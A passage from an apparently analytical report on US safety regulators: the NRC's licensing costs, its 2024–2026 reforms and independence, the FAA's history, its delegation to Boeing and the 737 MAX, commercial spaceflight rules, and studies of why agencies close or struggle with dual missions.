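Many people make the opposite complaint, that the NRC's single mission makes it too cautious. The public will blame it for an accident but not for a nuclear plant that was never built, even though a coal plant may run in its place. The NRC's decisions gave almost no weight to the deaths that nuclear power prevents by reducing air pollution, which Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated at about 1.8 million worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

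Licensing has been slow. The NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million developing its design and preparing the application, and the technical review then took about three and a half years. Recent reviews have been faster. Judi Greenwald, who runs the pro-nuclear think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, reports in *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (2026) that the NRC reviewed TerraPower's construction permit in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and expected to finish two others in about the same time. The comparison with Vogtle slightly overstates the improvement, because the Vogtle license covered both building and running the reactors, whereas TerraPower still needs an operating license.

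Applicants also pay for the review, because Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the industry. In 2025 the NRC charged $318 an hour, and that October, at Congress's direction, it cut the rate for advanced reactors to $148. A review that takes 40,000 hours would cost $12.7 million at the old rate and $5.9 million at the new one. Either amount is a tiny part of the price of a large plant but could be a serious expense for a company with a very small reactor.

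The bigger question is how much regulation adds to construction costs. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff (1981) found that the cost of a new plant, per unit of capacity and after inflation, rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. He attributed the increase largely to stricter safety standards, which he thought necessary because the number of plants was growing. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blamed regulators for quadrupling the cost of plants by the 1980s. He emphasized that rules kept changing during construction, so builders had to tear out and replace finished work.

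A more recent study by Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) gives regulation a smaller role. It broke down the costs of American plants item by item and found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Labor on recent projects was also far less productive than planners expected. But the breakdown does not settle how much regulation contributed, because some engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy the NRC, and the cost data do not show whether plants would have hired them anyway.

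Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that reactor construction costs rose much less in several other countries than in the United States, and that they fell in South Korea, which built the same few designs repeatedly. So safety regulation does not always come with cost increases as large as America's, though American regulation may have been unusually disruptive.

Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the cost increase in the 1970s and 1980s, but it explains much less of the shortage of new plants since then. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle, for more than twice the original budget. The owners of another two, in South Carolina, spent about $9 billion before abandoning them. The owners of the other ten never started serious construction, mainly because natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat.

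### A new mission and a presidential order

In 2024 Congress tried to correct the NRC's incentives with the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, includes enabling the safe use of nuclear technology. This falls well short of the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to encourage the industry. Safety remains the NRC's main job, but it now has to consider whether a requirement is worth having. The act also cut the fees and let the NRC offer incentives to recruit staff. Greenwald counts 33 of the act's 36 required tasks as complete.

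President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. The order required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. It also set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for deciding whether to extend an existing reactor's license. The NRC was to weigh nuclear power's economic and security benefits alongside safety, and to reconsider how it limits radiation. The stated aim was to quadruple American nuclear capacity to about 400 gigawatts by 2050.

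The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* states that only two reactors have both begun construction and entered commercial service since 1978, and blames an "overly risk-averse culture" for the NRC's failure to license more. The count is accurate, but the explanation leaves out the dozen licensed reactors that companies chose not to finish. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation was really the obstacle.

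*Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) acknowledges that much of the order repeats what Congress had already asked for. The essay objects that the order seems mainly concerned with reducing regulation, and that it gives the NRC an enormous amount of extra work while suggesting a smaller staff. By February 2026 the NRC had lost more than 10 percent of its employees in a year, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026).

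The NRC (2026) also announced in February that it would reorganize into three groups, covering new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, with each group handling both licensing and inspection. It finished the reorganization in June, three months early. The NRC expects the people who license a plant and those who inspect it to coordinate better. The risk is that a manager under pressure to meet a licensing deadline will now also supervise the inspectors.

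### Who controls the commission

On June 13, 2025, the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email. He had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, and he called his dismissal illegal. A year later, the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission made that claim much harder to defend. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted lighter regulation, resigned in the summer of 2025. She cited family reasons, but two people told Camacho that she was protesting or expected Trump to fire her.

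An earlier order, from February 2025, requires the NRC to send its significant draft rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. If the two cannot agree, the president decides. The review has sometimes delayed rules, despite the administration's goal of speed. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but the draft then spent 211 days at the White House.

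Most reviews have been much shorter. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) lists 20 reviews completed by September 1. The three that began in 2025 took between 117 and 211 days, while the 17 that began in 2026 averaged about 47 days.

The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, has also gained influence. Camacho reports that one of the department's legal advisers sits on a steering committee that proposes changes at the NRC. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that the same adviser had said at a meeting that the NRC would "rubber-stamp" designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already approved. Wright said he objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said the adviser had only proposed that the agencies do their reviews at the same time.

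Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that this amounts to "politicians and the industry influencing the regulator." Steve Burns, another Obama-era chairman, said White House review had made the NRC's rulemaking less transparent. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, said the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

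Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, rejects these criticisms. He says that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In June he said that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). Outsiders can't easily check his claim because the NRC does not publish enough. Even Greenwald, who supports many of the new rules, asked the NRC to release the commissioners' votes and explain what the steering committee does (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

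The arrangement revives part of the mission conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974, because the White House and the Energy Department both want rapid construction and both now have a say in the safety rules before the public sees them. Presidential control is not necessarily the problem. The Kemeny Commission also wanted a regulator whom the president could dismiss, but it expected the president to use that power to make the agency stricter.

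### The rules due in November 2026

The order's deadline for final rules was November 23, 2026. In March, officials said they were on target to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), but they missed it. By September, Nieh was saying that the work would continue "well into next year." The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) then showed 15 of 28 rules with final dates after the deadline. The rules for very small reactors, security, environmental reviews and radiation were all due in January or February 2027, and several others at the end of March.

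The radiation rule is the most disputed. The NRC has long required plants to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable," even when it is already below the legal limit. The requirement is based on the assumption that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size. Critics say it makes companies spend money to avoid doses smaller than those people receive from nature. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace the requirement with fixed thresholds, which it said would still adequately protect the public (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*).

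Two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, objected to the proposal in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They noted that it would let workers' doses be averaged over several years and allow higher limits for the public in some circumstances. They also asked what evidence would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had removed. The question matters because the agency is changing 47 regulations at once, and serious accidents are so rare that a weaker rule could look harmless for decades.

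The NRC finished some important rules in the fall. In October it let companies use test data from Energy and War Department reactors when applying for commercial licenses. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences from the test reactor that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule is therefore milder than the talk of rubber stamps suggested. Burns had said the real test would be how the NRC handled actual designs.

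Another rule sets a target of about a year for most contested hearings, which often used to take several years. Hearings will now begin before the staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This should save months, but opponents of a plant may have to make their case before they know everything the staff have found.

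In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts. In 1956 the old commission had kept the committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor from the public. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change, and Greenwald's group had recommended something similar. The change would spare the experts from reviewing familiar reactor designs again, but the hole at Davis-Besse appeared in a design that regulators had known for decades.

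## Aviation safety and commercial spaceflight, 1958 to 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the safety of American aviation and runs air traffic control. Airline travel became extremely safe under its supervision, but the agency also let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX, and two planes of that model crashed within five months of each other.

Congress created the FAA because of midair collisions. On June 30, 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard the two planes. Pilots there were responsible for seeing and avoiding other planes. The Commerce Department ran air traffic control at the time, with very little radar and no authority over military flights. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls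 the accident a major factor in the agency's creation.

Congress did not act for two years. *Air Law*, a law review note on the 1958 statute, says it took several more tragedies to show the urgency. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two airliners, killing 61 people. President Eisenhower asked for a new agency in June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23. The Federal Aviation Agency, as it was called until 1967, took over air traffic control and the job of writing safety rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept control of fares and routes and continued to investigate accidents.

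### An investigator that can blame the regulator

In 1967 the new National Transportation Safety Board took over accident investigation. It depended on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, for money and support until Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. Its five members determine the probable cause of an accident and make recommendations, but they cannot write rules or fine anyone. The FAA must answer the recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

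A regulator that investigates accidents in its own industry has an obvious reason to blame the pilot or the airline rather than itself. The National Transportation Safety Board lacks this conflict of interest because it does not regulate aviation. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years of FAA data. A year after the collision, it named the FAA's placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path as part of the probable cause. The FAA would probably not have stated this conclusion about itself so bluntly.

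The safety board has its own weaknesses. It has only about 400 employees and relies on manufacturers and airlines to help gather facts. Its independence from the White House is also in doubt because President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### How much safer flying became

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated how many passengers boarded commercial flights worldwide for each one who died:

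| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk to airline passengers fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century. Such a steady worldwide decline is hard to credit to one agency, particularly as engines, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same period. But better aircraft can't fully explain it. Airlines everywhere fly much the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet in 2018–2022 passengers in the countries with the worst records faced about 36 times the risk of those in the safest. Strong regulators probably account for some of that difference, along with richer airlines and better airports.

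The history of midair collisions gives clearer evidence. After a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, Congress ordered airliners to carry a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The FAA set a deadline of the end of 1993, and American airliners then had no fatal midair collision for 31 years. The next, in 2025, happened at about 300 feet, where the device gives no such instructions because a plane that low has no room to descend. The rule therefore seems to have worked almost perfectly at altitudes where the device could instruct pilots, though Congress deserves part of the credit for forcing the FAA to issue it.

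The FAA also benefits from a reporting system that it funds and NASA runs. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which they feared would punish them. These reports let the FAA learn about hazards before anyone dies, which steamboat inspectors could seldom do.

### ValuJet and the duty to promote

The 1958 act required the FAA to "encourage and foster" civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Critics objected to this combination for years, but Congress changed it only after a crash.

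ValuJet, a low-fare airline, started in 1993 with two planes and less than three years later had about 50. In February 1996 FAA staff who had studied its accidents suggested requiring the airline to be certified again, but their superiors did not require this. On May 11 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of a ValuJet DC-9 near Miami. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without safety caps and labeled them as empty. The plane crashed in the Everglades, killing 110 people.

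The safety board blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. After a cargo fire on another airliner in 1988, the board had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in such holds. The FAA refused because it concluded that they would cost more than they were worth, and it did not order them until 1998.

This is only moderate evidence of mission conflict, because a regulator with no duty to promote aviation might also have compared costs and benefits. The government's behavior after the crash looks worse. The secretary of transportation and the head of the FAA both assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but the FAA grounded the airline five weeks later.

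In October 1996 Congress took the word "promoting" out of the FAA's duties and made safety its highest priority. The change was much smaller than people often suggest. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they were responding to public perceptions and did not intend to alter the FAA's organization or functions. The statute still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, it moved the regulators to a different agency.

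### Why the FAA lets companies check themselves

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual plane is safe to operate. The FAA has long delegated much of the work for both certificates to employees of the manufacturers.

The FAA originally chose these employees individually, and they reported directly to it, although the company paid them. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer selects them and manages them in a special unit. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA." But Boeing still controls its members' pay and careers, so their independence depends on managers not interfering with their work.

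Delegation saves the government a lot of money. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that ending it would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's policy, but the true numbers would surely be large. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than any outsider could, and the FAA struggles to match the industry's salaries.

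In theory, the FAA delegates routine work and keeps the new or dangerous parts for its own engineers. This works only if the FAA understands a design well enough to know which parts are dangerous, but it gets most of its information from the manufacturer.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 as an update of a 1960s design. Its engines were larger than the old ones and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down again by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

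MCAS took its readings from a single sensor, even though the plane had two. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. Boeing did not give the FAA a full safety assessment of the stronger version. FAA officials who did not know about the change approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

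The FAA had meanwhile delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing, going from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, later than most other countries' regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

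A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In a 2020 report, the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The report cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing unit that did the FAA's work, in which 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. A committee appointed by the secretary of transportation was much less critical and concluded that delegation was a sound system.

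In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Delegation made the deception easier because few people at the FAA were examining the system closely enough to notice what was missing. But delegation did not create the flaw in MCAS, and Boeing could have deceived a regulator that did all the work itself.

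The FAA also made a serious mistake unrelated to delegation. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote aviation and told it to put safety first more than 20 years earlier, so removing such a duty is not enough to make a regulator strict.

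### Boeing's powers since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to make the FAA examine the dangerous parts of a design first. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses for its certification unit, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The agency may not delegate work on a new safety-critical feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose systems like MCAS, and the act protects whistleblowers.

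The approval of the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, suggests that the FAA has changed how it works. The approval process took almost a decade and ended in August 2026. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical matters.

The FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of poor production quality, and has since restored it. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

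Some doubted that Boeing was ready to have its powers back. A Senate Commerce Committee document cites continuing reports of undue pressure on the unit, including from an expert panel that the 2020 act required. The inspector general had urged the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for returning powers to Boeing, and the FAA agreed to do so by September 30, 2025. The FAA renewed the unit's authority for three years from June 2025, before the criteria were due.

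In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates, alternating weekly with the FAA's own inspectors. The two sets of inspectors reported similar findings, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of them. The trial was sensible, but presumably everyone knew whose week it was. Both groups also inspected the planes at the end of production, when some faults are hidden. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself when the Alaska Airlines plane left the factory, and its inspectors did not catch the missing bolts. So the FAA's argument for returning the work, that its inspectors can do more good earlier on the production line, is fairly persuasive.

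The MAX has made people wary of similar arrangements elsewhere. (For AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favor outside auditors over companies "checking their own homework.")

### Licensing rockets and encouraging them

Congress opened the launch business to private companies in the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. The act made the Transportation Department responsible for licensing launches, and the department set up an Office of Commercial Space Transportation to handle the licensing. The office moved into the FAA in 1995. A year later Congress weakened the FAA's duty to promote aviation but did not change the office's duty to promote spaceflight. The U.S. Code still requires the department to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches.

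The office's safety work mainly protects people who are not on the rocket. A company must show that the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than one per 10,000 launches. It must also buy liability insurance, and the government promises to cover claims above the insured amount up to a much higher limit. Congress made a similar insurance arrangement for nuclear plants in 1957.

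Legislators have argued about the double duty for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes a 2021 hearing at which Representative Brian Babin said the double duty produced a balanced relationship between government and industry. Representative Peter DeFazio compared it to the aviation duty that Congress had changed after a crash. The Transportation Department last formally reviewed the question in 2008.

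A recent decision about falling debris gives DeFazio's side some support. Before each launch, the FAA marks out the airspace where debris could fall if the rocket broke up. It bars aircraft from the most dangerous part but lets some fly through the outer part. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the FAA used to allow no more than 6,412 such flights in any 12 months. That limit gave it 95 percent confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. These numbers imply a risk of about one in ten million per flight:

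−ln(0.95) ÷ (80 × 6,412) ≈ 0.0000001

In June 2026 the FAA removed the limit. Each flight through the zone is no more dangerous than before, but the total risk grows with the number of flights. At ten times the old limit, the chance of a fatal accident over 80 years would rise from 5 percent to about 40 percent. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wants as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. One Starship has already exploded and scattered debris over a wide area.

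The change helps launch companies, but it also spares airlines some detours and delays, so it is not a clear case of promotion overriding safety. The tone of the FAA's parent department is more clearly promotional. In October and November 2026 it announced eight proposed rules to simplify launch licensing. One announcement had the headline *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. The department says the proposals maintain its safety standards.

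### The learning period

The FAA has almost no power to protect the people aboard a commercial spacecraft. In 2004, the year the privately built SpaceShipOne reached space, Congress barred the agency for eight years from proposing most occupant safety rules. The agency may act only after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. Supporters call this ban the "learning period."

Spaceflight companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified it as safe. The passengers and the company also waive most claims against each other. Shavell argued that regulation and liability can each make up for the other's failings, but space passengers have very little protection from either and depend mainly on the companies' fear of losing customers.

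Congress extended the ban to 2015, then to 2023, and then by a few months at a time. In December 2024 it set the current expiry date of January 1, 2028. By then the ban, originally meant to last eight years, will have lasted about 23.

The industry argues that early rules could freeze designs before anyone knows which is safest. Its vehicles differ greatly, from capsules on rockets to a winged craft that an airplane drops in midair. The committee that advises the FAA on commercial space has said that the industry won't be ready for regulation until flights are routine, which "could take decades." Companies also doubt that the FAA has enough staff. In 2023 a senior SpaceX official said the FAA was already overwhelmed by its licensing work, and the agency's commercial space office has regularly had fewer employees than authorized.

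Another argument is that space passengers are volunteers who know they are taking a risk. This applies better to a wealthy adventurer than to an astronaut whose job requires the flight. As a customer, NASA protects its own astronauts by requiring any company that carries them to the space station to show that its design has no more than a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. Tourists on other vehicles have no such protection.

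The safety record is too short to support many firm conclusions. By May 2025 no passenger had died, but one of 36 commercial suborbital flights (2.8 percent) had ended in a fatal accident. Scheduled airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 flights in 2023. With so few suborbital flights, their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 15 percent, but even the lowest figure is more than 400 times the airline rate. All of the roughly 15 orbital flights had succeeded, but if one flight in 20 were fatal, there would still be a 46 percent chance of 15 successes in a row.

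The one fatal accident happened in October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California. The copilot had unlocked the movable tail too early. The safety board found that the builder had not guarded against such a mistake, and that the FAA's space office had waived some requirements without checking that the builder's alternative precautions were in place. It also found that managers had pressed the office's staff to finish reviews quickly and filtered their technical questions. The accident gave the FAA the legal power to write rules to protect people aboard, but the safety board did not recommend any, and the FAA wrote none.

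Companies and the FAA mostly disagree about whether industry standards have to come before regulation. Companies say they need time to share experience and agree on standards before rules follow. The FAA replies that the lack of rules may be one reason there are so few standards. A 2023 RAND Corporation study required by Congress supports the FAA on this point. It did not find that the ban had helped standards develop, and it recommended letting the ban expire. The industry's own advisers described companies' use of published standards as "minimal." Companies are also reluctant to share safety data with rivals, and unlike airlines they have no special legal protection for data they give the government voluntarily.

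The FAA has a stronger case than the industry. If freedom from regulation encouraged standards, two decades should have produced more of them. The worry that regulation will freeze designs is still reasonable, but the FAA plans to use performance standards, which should reduce that risk.

Rules will take years even if Congress lets the ban expire. In 2023 the FAA expected the process to take about five years, including 18 months for an advisory committee that it has already appointed. If the remaining steps take as long as the FAA expected, passengers will have no federal safety rules of this kind before about mid-2031.

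## What studies of many agencies show

The histories above cover about a dozen agencies, mostly famous ones, which may not be typical. Some scholars have counted or scored large numbers of agencies. Their best data are on survival, because it is much easier to find out when an agency closed than whether it did its job well.

### How often agencies close

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 175 agencies from 1923, or 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973. Later writers often cited the book as proof that agencies almost never die.

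Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of the research.

Much of the gap comes from the samples. Many of the agencies on Kaufman's 1923 list had already survived their early years. An agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, as the Federal Radio Commission did (1927 to 1934), would have been on neither list. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, which left out independent commissions. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that he readily admitted his selection favored continuity.

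The definition of termination also matters. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. The Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service therefore each count as one termination. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995 and ended most of its work. It also closed the National Biological Service, but most of that agency's people and functions moved to the Geological Survey.

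Suppose a government starts with 20 old agencies, and three of them close over the next 50 years. In that time it also creates 40 new ones. By the end, 12 of the new agencies have closed outright, 12 have merged into other agencies, and 16 survive. The death rate depends on who is counting:

| Agencies counted | Mergers count as deaths | Mergers do not count |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 old ones | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
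| The 40 new ones | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All 60 | 27 of 60 (45%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

In real data, the death rate of organisations also depends on what counts as a death. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, cites a study of American trade associations in which 10.6 percent disbanded over 83 years. The figure rises to 32.7 percent if it includes those that merged, changed into something else or vanished from the records.

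Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies of government bodies and ranked them by how broadly they define termination. A study of Ireland used the narrowest definition and found that 0.4 percent of bodies ended each year, while a study of Britain used the broadest and found 3.1 percent. The countries also differ, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap.

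The more useful findings for a purpose-built regulator are about which agencies last. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. An agency's risk of ending was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. Of the twelve studies Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, five checked whether regulators outlast other bodies. Four found that they do, and the fifth found no effect. Some of the twelve reuse Lewis's data, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

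Boin and colleagues followed 63 federal bodies that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and about half lasted no more than 12 years. Of those that ended, 83 percent ended while Democrats, who had created them, held the presidency and Congress. This fits poorly with Lewis's emphasis on hostile successors, but Democrats controlled both branches until 1947, and eight of the bodies were relief organizations for an emergency that passed. The sample is small and comes from an unusual period.

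### When the risk is highest

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. If so, the risk should be highest at the start. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, disagree. In their model, politicians cannot tell at first whether a new agency is any good, and they learn mainly from its failures, which are rare. They add up the losses the agency has caused, Z, and subtract what an average agency would have cost them by the same age, which is k per year for t years:

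S = Z − kt

They close the agency once S exceeds the cost of closing it plus an extra margin. The margin is there because closing an agency is hard to undo, so it is worth waiting for more evidence.

Suppose an average agency causes losses of $20 million a year, closing one costs $80 million, and the margin is $30 million. A five-year-old agency with two failures of $100 million each has an S of $100 million, which is its $200 million in losses minus the $100 million an average agency would have caused by that age. It survives because its S is below $110 million, the closing cost plus the margin, but one more such failure would lead to its closure. A 20-year-old agency with the same two failures has an S of −$200 million and could have two more without exceeding the average losses for its age. A new agency has not had time to fail, so the risk of closure starts low, rises to a peak and then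 falls.

Among 398 of Lewis's agencies, excluding those meant to be temporary, the risk of being closed peaked about five years after creation. It rose again at 28 years, but few agencies in the sample were that old. Agencies were also less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, which is surprising because politicians usually say they are closing agencies to save money. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving staff and buying off opponents.

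Their study has no data on failures, so it could not test whether closures follow failures. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, executive agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Survival is therefore weak evidence of good performance. Most of the regulators in the earlier sections lasted for decades, so they are a sample of survivors.

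### Regulators with more than one job

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan studied mission conflict across many agencies using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the George W. Bush administration used to grade about 1,000 federal programs. Half of each score was for results, and the rest was for purpose, planning and management. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored lower on average than agencies that only regulated.

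This supports the usual complaint about mission conflict, but the measure has problems. The White House budget office assigned the grades and gave credit for clear, measurable goals, so an agency with two competing goals could lose points for that alone, even if it served the public well. Congress may also give several jobs to one agency because the problem is unusually complicated, in which case dividing the work would not make it easier.

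Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department. The service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their drilling. On April 20, 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. In May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service broken up. By October 2011, three bodies had replaced it, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

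Many people blamed the disaster on oil money's influence on the service. Royalties and leases brought in billions of dollars a year. In 2008, Interior's inspector general had reported that employees who sold the government's share of the oil took gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with people from the industry. A 2010 report found that safety inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and other gifts.

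Carrigan thinks this explanation is too simple. The 2008 scandal took place in a Colorado office that had no role in safety, and the revenue staff already worked largely apart from the offshore regulators. He thinks the service favored drilling mainly because elected politicians and much of the public wanted more of it. Congress had let a long-standing ban on drilling off most of the coast lapse in 2008, and President Obama proposed opening new areas three weeks before the blowout. Carrigan's argument is a good reply to the charge of capture, but it does not excuse the Louisiana inspectors.

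A presidential commission also found that the service's staff lacked the training and experience in petroleum engineering to oversee deepwater drilling. No federal rule required a negative pressure test, which shows whether the cement at the bottom of a well is holding. The crew on the rig did the test anyway and misread it. A regulator responsible only for safety could easily have had the same gap in its rules. The Interior Department began requiring the test in October 2010, a year before safety had its own bureau.

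Splitting an agency can also make coordination worse. Officials who choose which tracts to lease need engineers to tell them about the dangers there, and the engineers need the geological data that the leasing staff collect. Separate agencies may duplicate each other's studies or fail to share what they know. Before 1982, one Interior bureau leased offshore tracts while another supervised the drilling, and the department created the Minerals Management Service partly by combining them. After the new split, a company needed one bureau to approve its exploration plan and another to issue its drilling permit. Congressional auditors reported in 2016 that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

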